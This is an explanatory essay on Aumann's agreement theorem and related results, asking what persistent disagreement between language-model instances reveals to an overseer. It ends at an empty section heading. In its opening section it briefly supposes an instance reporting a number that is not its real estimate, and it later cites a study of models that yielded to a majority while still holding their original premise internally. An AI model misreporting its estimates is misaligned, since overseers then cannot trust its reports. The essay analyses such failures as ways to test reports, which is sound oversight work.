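# What agreement theorems imply about persistent disagreement between AI model instances

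## What does Aumann's agreement theorem prove?

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two rational people who start from the same probabilities must hold the same opinion on a question once their opinions on it are common knowledge, even if they have seen different evidence. Economists have since used the theorem to show that such people cannot agree to bet against each other, and to work out when rational traders would decline to trade. More recently, some writers have applied it to AI language models, which can run in many sessions at once and read one another's answers.

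A model is a trained system with one fixed set of weights, the numbers learned in training. Each running session is an instance with its own context, which is the text and files its user has supplied. Instances with the same weights are copies. Suppose a software company has two copies of a model review the same change to its payment code and asks each for the probability that the change opens a security hole. The first answers 0.8 and the second 0.3. The company pastes each answer and its reasoning into the other's context and asks again. The answers are now 0.75 and 0.35, and they stay the same in a third round.

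The overseer, meaning the person or institution that must decide how far to trust what models report, could explain the gap in several ways. It may be sampling noise, because a language model picks each word partly at random and a second run of the first instance might have produced 0.5. The instances may have different information, for example if the first one's context includes an old bug report. They may have different priors, the probabilities an agent assigns before it receives the evidence in question, though this would be more surprising between copies than between two different models. One instance may have reasoned less far, following the payment data through one function while the other followed it through six. Or one of them may be reporting a number that is not its real estimate. Konigsberg, in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, also considers different priors and limited reasoning,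 but prefers the more radical explanation that language models have no beliefs, so the theorem does not apply to them.

The company can remove the noise by asking each instance the question a few hundred times and averaging the answers. A difference that remains after both this averaging and the exchange of reports is a persistent disagreement, the kind that Aumann's theorem seems to forbid.

### States, cells and common knowledge

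Aumann's model has a set of states, each a full description of one way the world might be, and exactly one of them is the true state. An event is a set of states, so "the change opens a security hole" is the set of all states in which it does. A prior gives every state a probability. The theorem assumes that both agents have the same prior, called a common prior, which means they would hold the same probabilities if they had the same information.

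A partition represents what an agent can learn by dividing the states into cells that do not overlap. The agent learns only which cell contains the true state. Its posterior for an event, the probability it assigns after learning this, is the share of that cell's prior probability that falls inside the event.

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives an example with nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. Agent 1's cells are {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}, and agent 2's are {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}. The event is {3,4}, and the true state is 1. Agent 1 learns that the state is 1, 2 or 3. One of these is in the event, so agent 1's posterior is 1/3. Agent 2 learns that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4. Two of these are in the event, so agent 2's posterior is 1/2.

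The agents disagree, even though each knows the other's opinion before either has spoken. Agent 1 can work out that agent 2 must be in the cell {1,2,3,4} and so must hold 1/2. Agent 2 cannot tell whether agent 1 is in {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}, but the posterior is 1/3 in both. This does not contradict Aumann's theorem, which requires the opinions to be common knowledge, meaning that both agents know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The second condition fails here, because agent 2 does not know that agent 1 knows agent 2's opinion. As far as agent 2 can tell, the state might be 4, in which case agent 1 would be in the cell {4,5,6} and unable to tell whether agent 2 held 1/2 (in state 4) or 0 (in states 5 and 6).

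Aumann found a way to identify common knowledge without checking every link in an endless chain. The procedure starts at the true state, moves to any state that shares a cell with it in either agent's partition, and repeats from each new state until no more turn up. An event is common knowledge exactly when it contains every state that can be reached this way. Liang pictures an ant that crawls along one agent's cell and then crosses to the other agent's. From state 1, the ant gets to 4 through agent 2's cell, to 6 through agent 1's, then to 8 and then to 9. It can reach every state, so at the outset the agents have common knowledge only that the state is somewhere between 1 and 9.

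No finite part of the chain is enough. *Agreement and Disagreement in a Non-Classical World* (Brandenburger, Contreras-Tejada and colleagues) cites known examples in which two agents know each other's probabilities, and know that they know them to some high order, but still disagree. Common knowledge can arise in ordinary situations, though. Two people who watch something happen in plain sight of each other have common knowledge of it, and Aumann added that two people who tell each other their posteriors, and trust each other, have common knowledge of those posteriors.

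### The proof

The full theorem is that if two agents have the same prior p, and it is common knowledge between them that agent 1's posterior for an event A is q₁ and agent 2's is q₂, then q₁ = q₂.

Let C be the set of states that the walk can reach from the true state. C consists of whole cells of agent 1, because a walk that enters a cell can reach all of it. Agent 1's posterior is q₁ in every one of those cells, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge that it is q₁. So for each cell K of agent 1 inside C,

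p(A ∩ K) = q₁ × p(K).

Add these equations up over all the cells in C. The left sides sum to p(A ∩ C) and the right sides to q₁ × p(C), which gives

p(A ∩ C) = q₁ × p(C).

C also consists of whole cells of agent 2, so the same addition over those cells gives p(A ∩ C) = q₂ × p(C). Since p(C) is not zero, q₁ and q₂ are equal. Aumann called the result "mathematically trivial" once one has the right framework, and said he published it with some diffidence.

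The key step in the proof is averaging. If every class in a school is 40% girls, the school is 40% girls. If the same pupils are also sorted into sports teams, one team each, the teams can't all be 60% girls, because the school would then be 60% girls. The school stands for C, the classes for agent 1's cells, and the teams for agent 2's. Each agent's posterior is the same in every cell, so it must equal the overall figure for C, which means the two posteriors are equal.

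*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) explains the proof without symbols. John and Mary have each glimpsed a car, and it is common knowledge that John estimates its age at X years and Mary at Y. If John forgot everything except that these estimates are common knowledge, he would no longer know whether he chose X because he had a clear view or because he knows cars. But he would know that he had a good reason, so X would still be his best estimate. By the same reasoning, Mary's would still be Y if she forgot as much. Both would then have the same information, so if they share a common prior, X and Y must be equal.

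### A conversation over nine states

In the nine-state example, the agents' opinions are not yet common knowledge, so the theorem does not apply. Their opinions can become common knowledge through conversation, even if they share only their current probabilities for the event. Liang has the agents announce these simultaneously, but having them take turns makes the effect of each announcement easier to see.

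| Speaker | Announces | States ruled out | Reason | States left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | In the cell {7,8,9} agent 1 would have announced 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Agent 2 | 1/2 | 5, 6 | In either of these agent 2 would have announced 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Agent 1 | 1/3 | 4 | With 5 and 6 gone, agent 1 in state 4 would have been sure of the event and announced 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Agent 2 | 1/3 | none | Agent 2 now has the same three states in view as agent 1 | 1 to 3 |

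In the third line, agent 1 repeats its initial opinion after hearing a different one. This repetition changes agent 2's mind, though someone reading the transcript could mistake it for obstinacy. If agent 1 had been looking at {4,5,6}, it would have concluded from agent 2's 1/2 that the state was 4, and would have changed its opinion. Neither agent learned anything new about the state from the first two announcements, because agent 2 already knew from its own cell that the state was not 7, 8 or 9, and agent 1 already knew that it was not 5 or 6. But the announcements made these facts public, so agent 2 could reason about what agent 1 would have concluded from them.

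Agent 2 moves all the way to 1/3 while agent 1 does not move at all, so they do not reach agreement by haggling. The final opinion can even lie outside the range of the opening ones. *We Can't Disagree Forever*, an online review of the 1982 paper of the same name by the economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis, includes an example. A coin is biased 90% towards heads or 90% towards tails, with even odds of each. It is flipped twice, and two people each see one flip, without knowing whether the other saw the same one. Both see heads, so each assigns probability 0.9 to the coin being biased towards heads. When the first announces this, the second moves up to about 0.94, because they may have seen two different flips that both landed heads.

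Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that a conversation of this kind always ends in agreement. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) restates the result for two agents who have a common prior over a finite set of states and take turns announcing their posteriors, each updating on what the other has announced. After finitely many turns, they stop changing their minds and their posteriors are equal. As in the table, this happens because announcements can rule out only finitely many states. Once they stop ruling out states, the posteriors are common knowledge, and Aumann's theorem implies that they are equal.

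Before that point, the agents can announce almost any sequence of opinions. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's 1982 paper already contained conversations in which two agents repeat different numbers for as many rounds as one likes and then suddenly agree. Their 2023 paper shows that, for any finite sequence of alternating opinions strictly between 0 and 1, one can construct a set of states, a common prior and a pair of partitions under which two perfectly rational agents would produce exactly that sequence. One of their examples is 3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4. If an agent announces 0 or 1, however, a rational partner must agree in the next announcement, because certainty amounts to a claim of proof.

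The two code reviewers' three rounds of 0.8 against 0.3, settling at 0.75 against 0.35, are therefore compatible with honest and faultless reasoning from a common prior. No transcript of that sort could by itself prove otherwise. However, the construction works backwards from the transcript, adding whatever states it needs, and some of the resulting partitions are very contrived. It shows that stubborn-looking exchanges can be rational, but not how often they are.

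A probability alone is also a poor summary of the evidence behind it, which is one reason rational agents may need several rounds of exchange to agree. In Aumann's example, two people estimate the chance that a coin will next come up heads, both starting from the view that every bias is equally likely. Someone who has seen one toss, a head, should answer 2/3, and so should someone who has seen three heads and a tail. If one person says 2/3 and the other says 1/3, and neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, they cannot tell how much weight each estimate deserves, so they have to keep exchanging revised estimates.

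Agreement also doesn't mean that the agents have pooled all their information. In an example from the same review, Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that the two results match. Each answers 1/6 whatever they roll. Their agreement is common knowledge from the start, so if both dice show a six, repeating 1/6 will never reveal it. If either of them had announced their roll instead, the other would have known immediately that the dice matched. Similarly, the two agents in the nine-state example settle on a probability of 1/3 for an event that did not occur.

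### What the proof assumes

Aumann states his theorem in one sentence with two conditions, the same priors and common knowledge of posteriors. His proof also relies on four assumptions that Lederman sets out in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*. It must be common knowledge which prior the agents share, that each agent updates by conditioning on the evidence, that an agent who knows something knows that it knows it, and that nobody updates on a falsehood. Lederman weakens these assumptions one at a time, and each time finds a case in which two agents share a prior, update correctly, have common knowledge of each other's probabilities, and still disagree. The theorem therefore guarantees agreement only when both parties are rational, start from the same prior, and can take this for granted about each other.

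Aumann also assumed that every cell has a prior probability above zero. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) shows how agreement can fail without this assumption. In its example, Alice and Bob share a prior that puts all its weight on one state, but the true state is a different one. The prior doesn't determine what to believe after an event of probability zero, so the two use separate rules. It can then be common certainty between them that Alice gives an event probability 1 while Bob gives it probability 0. Common certainty means that each assigns probability 1 to the other's opinion, to the other's doing the same, and so on.

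In 2026 Scott Kominers of Harvard and a group from the company Axiom Math wrote the theorem out in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The published code, Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree*, contains a full formal proof of the theorem, though press coverage made it sound as if the theorem had needed rescuing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Economists have been teaching an unproven proof for 50 years*, reported that Axiom's system had flagged a gap in the foundations, an assumption that Aumann had stated but not proved. The more useful result is a record of which premises the proof uses, which the accompanying paper's title calls "assumption accounting".

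There is some dispute over whether the accounting turned up anything new. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentioned the formalisation in his blog post *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem* and asked in the discussion below it what anyone had learned, since the need for a common prior has been plain for half a century. A reader, Michael Frank Martin, replied that the theorem doesn't need a full common prior. It is enough for the two agents' priors to give A the same probability conditional on the single event C. The pencil-and-paper proof supports Martin, because its conclusion depends on the prior only through the ratio p(A ∩ C)/p(C). Yang and Brandenburger reach a related result in a different way, by replacing the common prior with the requirement that the agents' probabilities match on the smallest event that both could have as their information.

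If the two agents have different priors, p₁ and p₂, and everything else stays the same, the same proof gives q₁ = p₁(A | C) and q₂ = p₂(A | C). The lasting gap between their opinions is then exactly the gap between the probabilities their priors assign to A given C. If their priors agree on that probability, the agents cannot agree to disagree about A, even if they differ widely about everything else.

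The conditions need not hold perfectly either. Axiom's code includes a second version of the theorem for p-belief, in which the agents are confident to degree p, rather than certain, of what they have in common. This means, as Cowen and Hanson explain, that if John and Mary each see only a small chance that the other is lying, misheard or uses words differently, their estimates can differ only by a correspondingly small amount. A gap as wide as 0.75 against 0.35 is hard to explain by such a slight doubt.

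### What a lasting disagreement shows

The theorem proves that if all of these conditions hold, the opinions are equal. So if the opinions differ, at least one of the conditions fails. The theorem does not identify which one, and the proof gives no reason to think that one is more likely to fail than another.

Each explanation for the two code reviewers' disagreement corresponds to a different failure. If their priors differ at the point that matters, they lack a common prior. If one has reasoned less far, it has not conditioned correctly on its evidence. If one has seen a bug report that the other has not, this alone breaks no condition, since the theorem allows any amount of private information. But it does mean that the exchange stopped before their opinions became common knowledge. Aumann's theorem concerns what agents believe, while an overseer sees only what they report. A dishonest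 report does not give the agent's posterior, and neither does a report that random sampling would have made different on another run.

The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. In 1976, Aumann conceded that his theorem might count as evidence against that view, since people who respect each other still disagree strongly. He did not think the evidence was conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic errors in working out their posteriors, like those the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented. Persistent disagreement could therefore be evidence against either common priors or flawless reasoning, and the theorem does not establish which.

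*Aumann-agreement is common*, an online essay, points out that people settle most differences of opinion so fast that they never think of them as disagreements. For example, a traveller who does not know when the ferry leaves reads the timetable and believes it. The differences that last long enough to be noticed are largely those where trust or some other condition was missing from the start. Commenters objected that reading a timetable is a one-way transfer of information without common knowledge, so it hardly counts as Aumann agreement. That is a fair objection to the label, but lasting disagreements are still an unrepresentative sample. An overseer who looks only at exchanges in which two instances failed to converge will miss most of the cases that met the conditions.

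## Do language models meet the theorem's conditions?

Two copies of one model look more like Aumann's agents than any two people do. They have the same weights, so they give the same distribution of answers to the same text, and an overseer can show each of them everything the other writes. Konigsberg accepts that the resemblance is strong on the surface, but argues that it is weaker than it looks on every condition and that one condition, the requirement that agents have beliefs, is not met at all.

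| Condition | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Common prior | Holds almost exactly, unless their instructions give them different roles | Fails strictly speaking, though the gap on a given question may be small |
| Private information (allowed, not required) | Present when their contexts differ | Present when their contexts differ, and arguably in their training data |
| Bayesian updating | Holds roughly at best, with the same faults in both | Holds roughly at best, with different faults |
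| Common knowledge of posteriors | Nearly holds for reports, if both see one transcript and know that both see it | The same, but each has less reason to assume that the other reasons as it does |
| Beliefs | Disputed | Disputed |
| Same rule from information to action (replaces the prior and updating in one version of the theorem) | Holds literally for identical text | Fails |

### Priors, evidence and exchange

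In a language model, the weights act as the prior and the context supplies the evidence. Copies have the same weights, so they share a prior about as closely as is possible for systems that nobody designed as Bayesian reasoners. But a context contains instructions as well as evidence. Suppose the software company tells one copy to act as a suspicious auditor and the other to act as a supportive colleague. Neither instruction contains any information about the payment code, but the copies will probably still give different estimates, as two people with different priors would.

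Konigsberg warns against inferring a common prior from shared training data. Two training runs on the same text that start from different random numbers produce different weights, so he concludes that any two distinct models "trivially" lack a common prior. But the difference between their priors can be very small. If two models' priors for an event, conditional on what is common knowledge, differ by 0.01, the models can agree to disagree about it by at most 0.01.

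Konigsberg correctly finds that two instances with the same prompt have no private information. But people often use several instances because one context can't hold all the material, and each instance may then know things the others don't. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) gave two agents different partial maps of the same six-by-six maze. Each map hid half of the cells, but together they showed the whole maze. The agents took turns sending short messages about the next move.

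The same experiment gives some reason to doubt that models update like Bayesians. The researchers compared pairs that named only a move with pairs that stated a probability for every possible move. For GPT-5 and two smaller, later OpenAI models, stating probabilities worked no better than naming a move, or worked worse, and for GPT-4.1-mini it helped only slightly, even though probabilities carry more information. The probabilities were not calibrated (calibrated forecasts of 0.7 turn out true about 70% of the time). When the researchers trained a small network on 100 other mazes to correct each forecast before passing it on, the success rate at least doubled for all four models. For GPT-5.4-nano, most of that gain came from the fact that the correct move was down or right 97% of the time, and a rule that overrode every forecast of up or left did about as well as the trained correction. For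 GPT-5, the correction did slightly better than the rule, which suggests that its probabilities contained some usable information about the particular maze.

Konigsberg's own objection about updating is that models are inconsistent. A Bayesian who says that P is true must also say that not-P is false, but a language model may say that both are true. He offers no measurements, but *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) cites studies in which models' accuracy fell after superficial changes to familiar problems.

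Common knowledge looks easier to arrange. If the company pastes both answers into both contexts and tells both instances that it has done so, both know the two answers and each knows that the other knows them. If the company doesn't tell them, the chain of knowledge can break where it did in the nine-state example. A slight weakness in the chain matters little, as with p-belief. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that another weakened form of common knowledge still rules out substantial disagreement. A harder problem is that an instance may not use the text pasted into its context. When Shi and colleagues passed on each agent's full response instead of a short message, the success rate fell almost to zero for both models they tried, though one of them could solve more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole map.

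### Konigsberg's case against model beliefs

All of this assumes that a model's answer expresses something like a posterior. Konigsberg denies this, arguing that beliefs have three features that model outputs lack.

Beliefs are about the world, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words. It may write "the probability of rain tomorrow is 70%" because that sentence is a likely continuation of the prompt, without having assigned a probability of 0.7 to rain. Beliefs also persist and change with evidence. A model that appears to change its mind in a debate has only received a longer input and computed a new output from it. Finally, a belief belongs to a subject, someone with a stake in the matter whose opinions form a coherent view of the world.

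He adds an argument about information. Two of Aumann's agents differ because they have observed different things, which Konigsberg calls informational divergence. Two models differ because training has given them different rules for turning inputs into outputs, which he calls functional divergence. He holds that the theorem has nothing to say about the second kind. Three definitions make the contrast precise:

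- **Genuine disagreement.** Two agents share a prior P and have partitions Π₁ and Π₂. They genuinely disagree about an event A at state ω if P(A | Π₁(ω)) ≠ P(A | Π₂(ω)).
- **Pseudo-disagreement.** Two random processes f₁ and f₂ turn an input into a distribution of outputs. They pseudo-disagree about an input x if f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x), which covers both different distributions and different samples from similar ones.
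- **Intra-model pseudo-disagreement.** Two samples from the same f(x) differ.

He then argues informally for two propositions. The first is that genuine disagreement has evidential content. Under Aumann's conditions, an agent who learns that the other holds a different posterior can infer that the true state is one in which the other would hold it. This generally excludes some states the agent had thought possible, but not always. In the nine-state example, agent 1 could exclude nothing from its own cell on first hearing 1/2. The second is that pseudo-disagreement is empty. If two models diverge on x, their divergence excludes no state of the world, and an observer learns only about the models' output distributions.

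If Konigsberg is right, several common practices rest on a mistake. Three doctors who agree on a diagnosis have each made an at least partly independent judgement, whereas three models that agree may simply be sampling from similar distributions produced by similar training. Konigsberg accepts that drawing many answers can turn up a rare correct one, but he regards this as a search method. He also accepts that wide divergence can indicate a hard or ambiguous question, but he regards it as a fact about how the question relates to the training data.

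### Evidence without belief

The second proposition is nearly true for copies that receive the same text. If an overseer already knew the full distribution of a model's answers to a question, one more answer would add no information about the payment code. A difference between two single answers would then be noise, and researchers can measure its size by repeated sampling. But an overseer rarely knows the distribution. Getting one yes and one no makes it less likely that the model answers yes nearly every time. If near-unanimous answers are more often correct, this is some evidence about whether yes is correct.

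The definition compares outputs for a single input x, so it does not cover copies that have read different files. If one code reviewer has an old bug report in its context and the other does not, the first one's 0.8 partly reflects a document that the second has not seen. This is private information in Aumann's sense. In a clear example from the maze study, researchers trained small networks to predict the next move, and the networks' success rose over four rounds of exchanging probabilities. By Konigsberg's criteria these networks have no more beliefs than a chatbot, yet their outputs carried information about parts of the maze that the receiving network could not see. Because they were trained for this task, the result shows that such an exchange is possible, but not that chatbots can do it without that training.

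When different models share the same context, the dispute is about how to classify their training data. Konigsberg argues that divergence between differently trained models carries information about the models, not about the world. But a fact about a model can also be evidence about the world. A doctor who has treated a thousand cases of a disease maps symptoms to diagnoses differently from a new graduate. Most people would say that the doctor has seen more evidence, though one could also call this a functional difference. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of reports of payment fraud may rate a code change as riskier because of what those reports contained. A theorist can treat the reports as part of the prior or as private information acquired earlier, and the second choice leaves room for a common prior before training. Some differences can't be treated this way, because neither the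 random numbers that start a training run nor a developer's preference for a cautious tone contains any information about payment code.

An observer can also use a model's output without settling any of this. Suppose that one code change in ten opens a security hole. Past reviews show that model X flags 80% of the dangerous changes and 20% of the harmless ones, while model Y flags 60% and 5%, and their errors are independent. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

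| Which models flag the change | Probability of a hole |
|---|---|
| Both | 84% |
| Only Y | 25% |
| Only X | 16% |
| Neither | 1% |

Someone who learns that the two models disagreed, but not which one flagged the code, should raise their estimate from 10% to about 18%, so the disagreement is evidence about the code. The assumption of independent errors is optimistic, because real models often make the same mistakes. Correlated errors would change the figures but would not generally return them all to 10%.

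Konigsberg comes close to this point when he discusses research showing that models' internal states track the truth of statements. He replies that a thermometer also tracks temperature without believing that it is cold. This is a good argument that tracking is not belief, but it counts against his second proposition, because people consult thermometers to learn the temperature. He also replies that training can separate a model's internal state from its output. *Silent Dissent* (2026) supports this. In three of the four models it examined, some agents that gave in to a unanimous majority still internally represented the premise behind their original answer, though they no longer stated it. A loose connection between state and output makes the output weaker evidence, though not worthless, and an overseer would need to measure how much weaker.

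The theorem also requires less than Konigsberg's account of belief does. Aumann's proof adds up conditional probabilities over cells and doesn't assume an agent with stakes, a worldview, or a memory to revise. An agent's posterior depends only on the prior and the current cell, much as a model's distribution of answers depends only on its weights and context. The proof does require that the reported numbers are probabilities of events in the world and behave like conditional probabilities. Whether models have beliefs in the theorem's sense therefore depends largely on whether their numbers meet these conditions. The maze results suggest that raw stated probabilities often don't, and that corrected ones do better. Some newer agreement theorems require calibration instead of full Bayesian rationality.

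### Agents who apply the same rule

One version of the theorem is about decisions instead of probabilistic beliefs. Bacharach presented it in *Some extensions of a claim of Aumann in an axiomatic model* (1985), and the economist Cave had independently made the same change in 1983. *Agreeing to Disagree: A Survey* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1997) retells a story that Aumann credited to Bacharach. Alice and Bob, two detectives from the same police school, investigate a murder separately. They would draw the same conclusion from the same clues, but they may have found different clues. The night before they must act, they tell each other only whom they plan to arrest. Once both plans are common knowledge, the detectives must be planning to arrest the same person.

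The theorem replaces the common prior with a decision function D, which takes a set of states representing what the agent knows and returns an action. Agents are like-minded if they have the same D. D must also satisfy the sure-thing principle: if it returns the same action for each of several mutually exclusive events, it must return that action for their union. For example, if Alice would arrest the butler whether a bloodstain turned out to be type A, B, AB or O, she should arrest him without waiting for the lab result.

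The proof resembles Aumann's. Let C again be the set of states that the walk can reach from the true state. Alice takes action a in all of her cells inside C, so the sure-thing principle gives D(C) = a. Bob takes action b in all of his cells inside C, so the principle also gives D(C) = b. Since D gives only one action for C, a = b.

Two copies of a model are exactly like-minded, whereas graduates of the same police school are only approximately so, because the copies share the same weights and the weights are the rule from information to action. Sampling makes this rule return a spread of actions, so D has to be the most frequent one. Konigsberg's objection doesn't apply here, since such a rule need not involve any belief.

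Agreement on an action can leave a lot of information unused, however. Shi and colleagues give an example with three hidden numbers, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Alice sees b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees b₂. The probability that action 1 is correct is

½ + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃.

Alice can't evaluate the last two terms without b₂, so she recommends whichever action b₁ favours. Bob's number can weaken that recommendation but can't reverse it, because 0.15 is less than 0.20. So he repeats her choice, she learns nothing from this, and they agree from then on. But in a quarter of cases, when b₂ is −1 and b₃ is +1, their combined information favours the other action, which they would have discovered by exchanging exact probabilities.

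### The trouble with the sure-thing principle

The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the principle with the example of a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Democrats would win the next election, or if he knew that the Republicans would. The businessman concludes that he should buy it now. Samet (2022), in *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree*, quotes Savage's remark that hardly any other principle of decision is so readily accepted. Yet people violate it. *Modeling Human Decision-making* (2018) describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir on a gamble that students could play twice. Students tended to accept the second round if they knew they had won or lost the first, but to decline if they did not know the result.

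In 1990 Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum raised a different objection, which applies even to agents who never make this mistake. Bacharach's proof uses D(C), the action an agent would take if it knew only that the state was somewhere in C. But C may be a union of several of Alice's cells, and in Aumann's model Alice's knowledge can never correspond to such a union. Samet explains why in an earlier paper, *Agreeing to disagree: The non-probabilistic case* (2010). If Alice knows the blood type in one state but not in another, then in the second state she knows that she is ignorant of the blood type, which she doesn't know in the first. So neither state is one in which she simply knows less.

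In Moses and Nachum's counterexample, as Bonanno and Nehring report it, two detectives with the same instructions investigate three suspects, A, B and C. A detective who knows who the culprit is should indict that person. One who has ruled out exactly one suspect should arrest whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet, and one who has ruled out nobody should make no arrest. Columbo has ruled out C, so he plans to arrest A. Maigret has no clues and plans no arrest. When Columbo announces his plan, Maigret can infer that Columbo has ruled out either B or C, but not which, so Maigret still can't rule anyone out. Both plans are now common knowledge, and they differ even though both detectives have followed their instructions.

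Companies often give models instructions of this form, such as "block the change if you can identify a fault, and otherwise refer it to a human". Two copies of a model that follow such a rule but see different files could disagree permanently, even if both are honest and make no errors.

Several economists have repaired the theorem. Moses and Nachum's repair keeps only the relevant part of what an agent knows, though Tarbush (2013), in *Agreeing on decisions*, notes that it isn't always obvious how to identify that part. Aumann and Hart, in *Agreeing on Decisions*, avoid the flaw with another formulation. Samet's 2010 repair compares two agents in the same state. If Bob knows that Alice knows everything he knows, and he knows her decision, he should adopt it. Maigret breaks this principle, because he knows that Columbo has at least as much information as he does and would arrest A. An overseer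 could test whether copies follow the principle by giving one copy all of the other's files and some more, telling the less informed copy about this, and seeing whether it adopts the better-informed copy's decision.

Tarbush adds to the model imaginary states in which one agent secretly knows less and everyone else's information is unchanged. His later paper, *Counterfactuals in “agreeing to disagree” type results* (2016), gives the example of a woman who takes an umbrella in bright sun for shade and in heavy rain for shelter. She always knows what the weather is, so the ordinary model contains no state in which she must choose without knowing. For a person, such a state may have to remain imaginary, but an overseer can produce it for a language model by running a fresh copy with one test result blanked out. The overseer can then check whether the sure-thing principle holds for that model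 and task by comparing this copy's decision with those of copies that saw a pass or a fail.

Framing effects, in which a change of wording changes the answer, are a more basic problem. The sure-thing principle assumes that D gives one action for each set of states. A language model's rule takes text as input, and many texts can describe the same set of states. Suppose a copy approves a change when its context says that 97 of 100 tests passed, but rejects the same change when its context says that 3 of 100 failed. Then D doesn't give one action for that set of states, and the proof doesn't apply. Two copies with the same weights, the same facts and full knowledge of each other's decisions could still disagree because someone summarised a file differently for each. An overseer can remove this cause by giving both copies the same wording, but both will then share any bias that the wording introduces.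 Asking each copy the question in several wordings would show how much its decision depends on the phrasing.

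## How much must honest agents exchange before they agree?

The two code reviewers stopped after three rounds, at 0.75 and 0.35. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that honest agents with a common prior agree after finitely many announcements, but that could mean a thousand. If honest agents normally needed that many, the software company could learn almost nothing from a gap after three rounds.

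In *The Communication Cost of Agreement*, Aaronson (2004) proves that two agents can roughly agree without telling each other nearly everything they know. He says he had once conjectured the opposite, which would have meant that honest people could disagree simply for lack of time.

### Aaronson's bound

The full proof is in a longer paper. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, considers two agents with a common prior who want to estimate a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a code change opens a security hole. They take turns announcing their current estimates. Aaronson allows them a small gap, ε, and a small chance of failure, δ. They count as agreeing once their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, according to the prior they share. This takes at most

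1/(δε²)

messages. With δ = 0.1, agreement to within 0.1 takes at most 1,000 messages and agreement to within 0.01 at most 100,000. The amount that each agent knows does not appear in the formula, so the limit is the same whether each has read one page or a million. Exact agreement is different. If each agent holds n bits of information, they may have to send all 2n bits to reach it.

The proof works by tracking squared error. Suppose Alice announces an estimate a, and Bob combines it with his own evidence to reach an estimate b. Bob's estimate now draws on everything that Alice's number revealed and on his own information as well, so on average it is at least as accurate as hers. If f is the true value and E stands for the average over the common prior, then

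E[(f − a)²] − E[(f − b)²] = E[(b − a)²].

The expected squared error falls by exactly the expected squared gap between the two estimates. As long as the gap is larger than ε with probability at least δ, each message reduces the expected squared error by more than δε². The error starts no higher than 1 and cannot go below 0, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages. Someone who knows only the prior can already keep the expected squared error down to 1/4, and starting from there reduces the two limits to 250 and 25,000.

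The 2004 talk gives a more intuitive explanation. An eavesdropper who hears only the announcements also forms an estimate, and while the agents disagree, each message moves it up or down by roughly ε. The eavesdropper cannot predict the direction, so the estimate follows a random walk. The walk must stop when it reaches 0 or 1, which takes about 1/ε² steps of size ε.

This unpredictability makes Bayesian conversations very unlike human ones. In Aaronson's example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. If both are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, because her own figure already allows for everything he might know. In a human conversation, she might expect him to move only to 10% or 15%, out of politeness. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value equals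 its present value a martingale. The software company could check its records for this pattern. Across all reviews where the first instance answers 0.8, the second instance's revised answers should average about 0.8. If they average 0.4, the second instance is giving the first's reports too little weight, or the two do not share a prior.

### What three rounds can show

The same arithmetic limits how long honest agents can stay far apart. Suppose the two code reviewers take turns. Every message that leaves a gap of 0.4 or more uses up at least 0.16 of squared error, and on average only 0.25 is available. The expected number of such messages is therefore at most 0.25/0.16, or about 1.6. Three such messages could occur in up to about half of exchanges, so they are weak evidence of anything. Sixteen could occur in at most one exchange in ten. Long disagreements like those Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis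 constructed are possible, but agents with a common prior should expect them to be rare.

A pattern over many reviews is much stronger evidence than a single exchange. If the gap stayed at 0.4 or more for three messages in two thirds of several hundred reviews, the reviews would average at least two such messages each, which exceeds the limit. The company could then conclude that some condition of the theorem fails, even though no conversation went past three messages.

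This conclusion depends on the shared prior being roughly right about the world. Aaronson's probabilities all come from that prior, and he points out that little can be proved if it is wrong, since the real world might consist mostly of states that both agents consider very unlikely. Copies of a model could have this problem if their training led them to underestimate the same possibilities.

In practice honest agents may need far fewer messages than the limit. Aaronson remarks that for "ordinary" functions, a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε) is usually enough. In base 2, this logarithm is about 3 for ε = 0.1 and about 7 for ε = 0.01. He had to construct a case that needs nearly 1/ε² messages. In it, Alice and Bob each hold a long string of hidden numbers, and they estimate a sum of products of neighbouring numbers from the two strings. Each announcement reveals one number, which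 settles the current disagreement but creates another by letting the listener evaluate a new term. Even in this case the agents could finish in two messages if they sent deliberately blurred versions of their numbers instead of announcing estimates. Agents in general can also replace precise announcements with two-bit reports of whether their estimate is higher than, lower than or close to what an eavesdropper would expect, though the proven limit is then about 3,000 times larger.

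For larger groups, Aaronson proves a limit of order Nd²/(δε²), where N is the number of agents and d is the largest number of steps a message needs to get from one agent to another. In his talk, he concludes that whenever two people disagree, the reason must be something other than a lack of time to talk. The proof supports this for agents who meet his assumptions.

### The cost of computing each message

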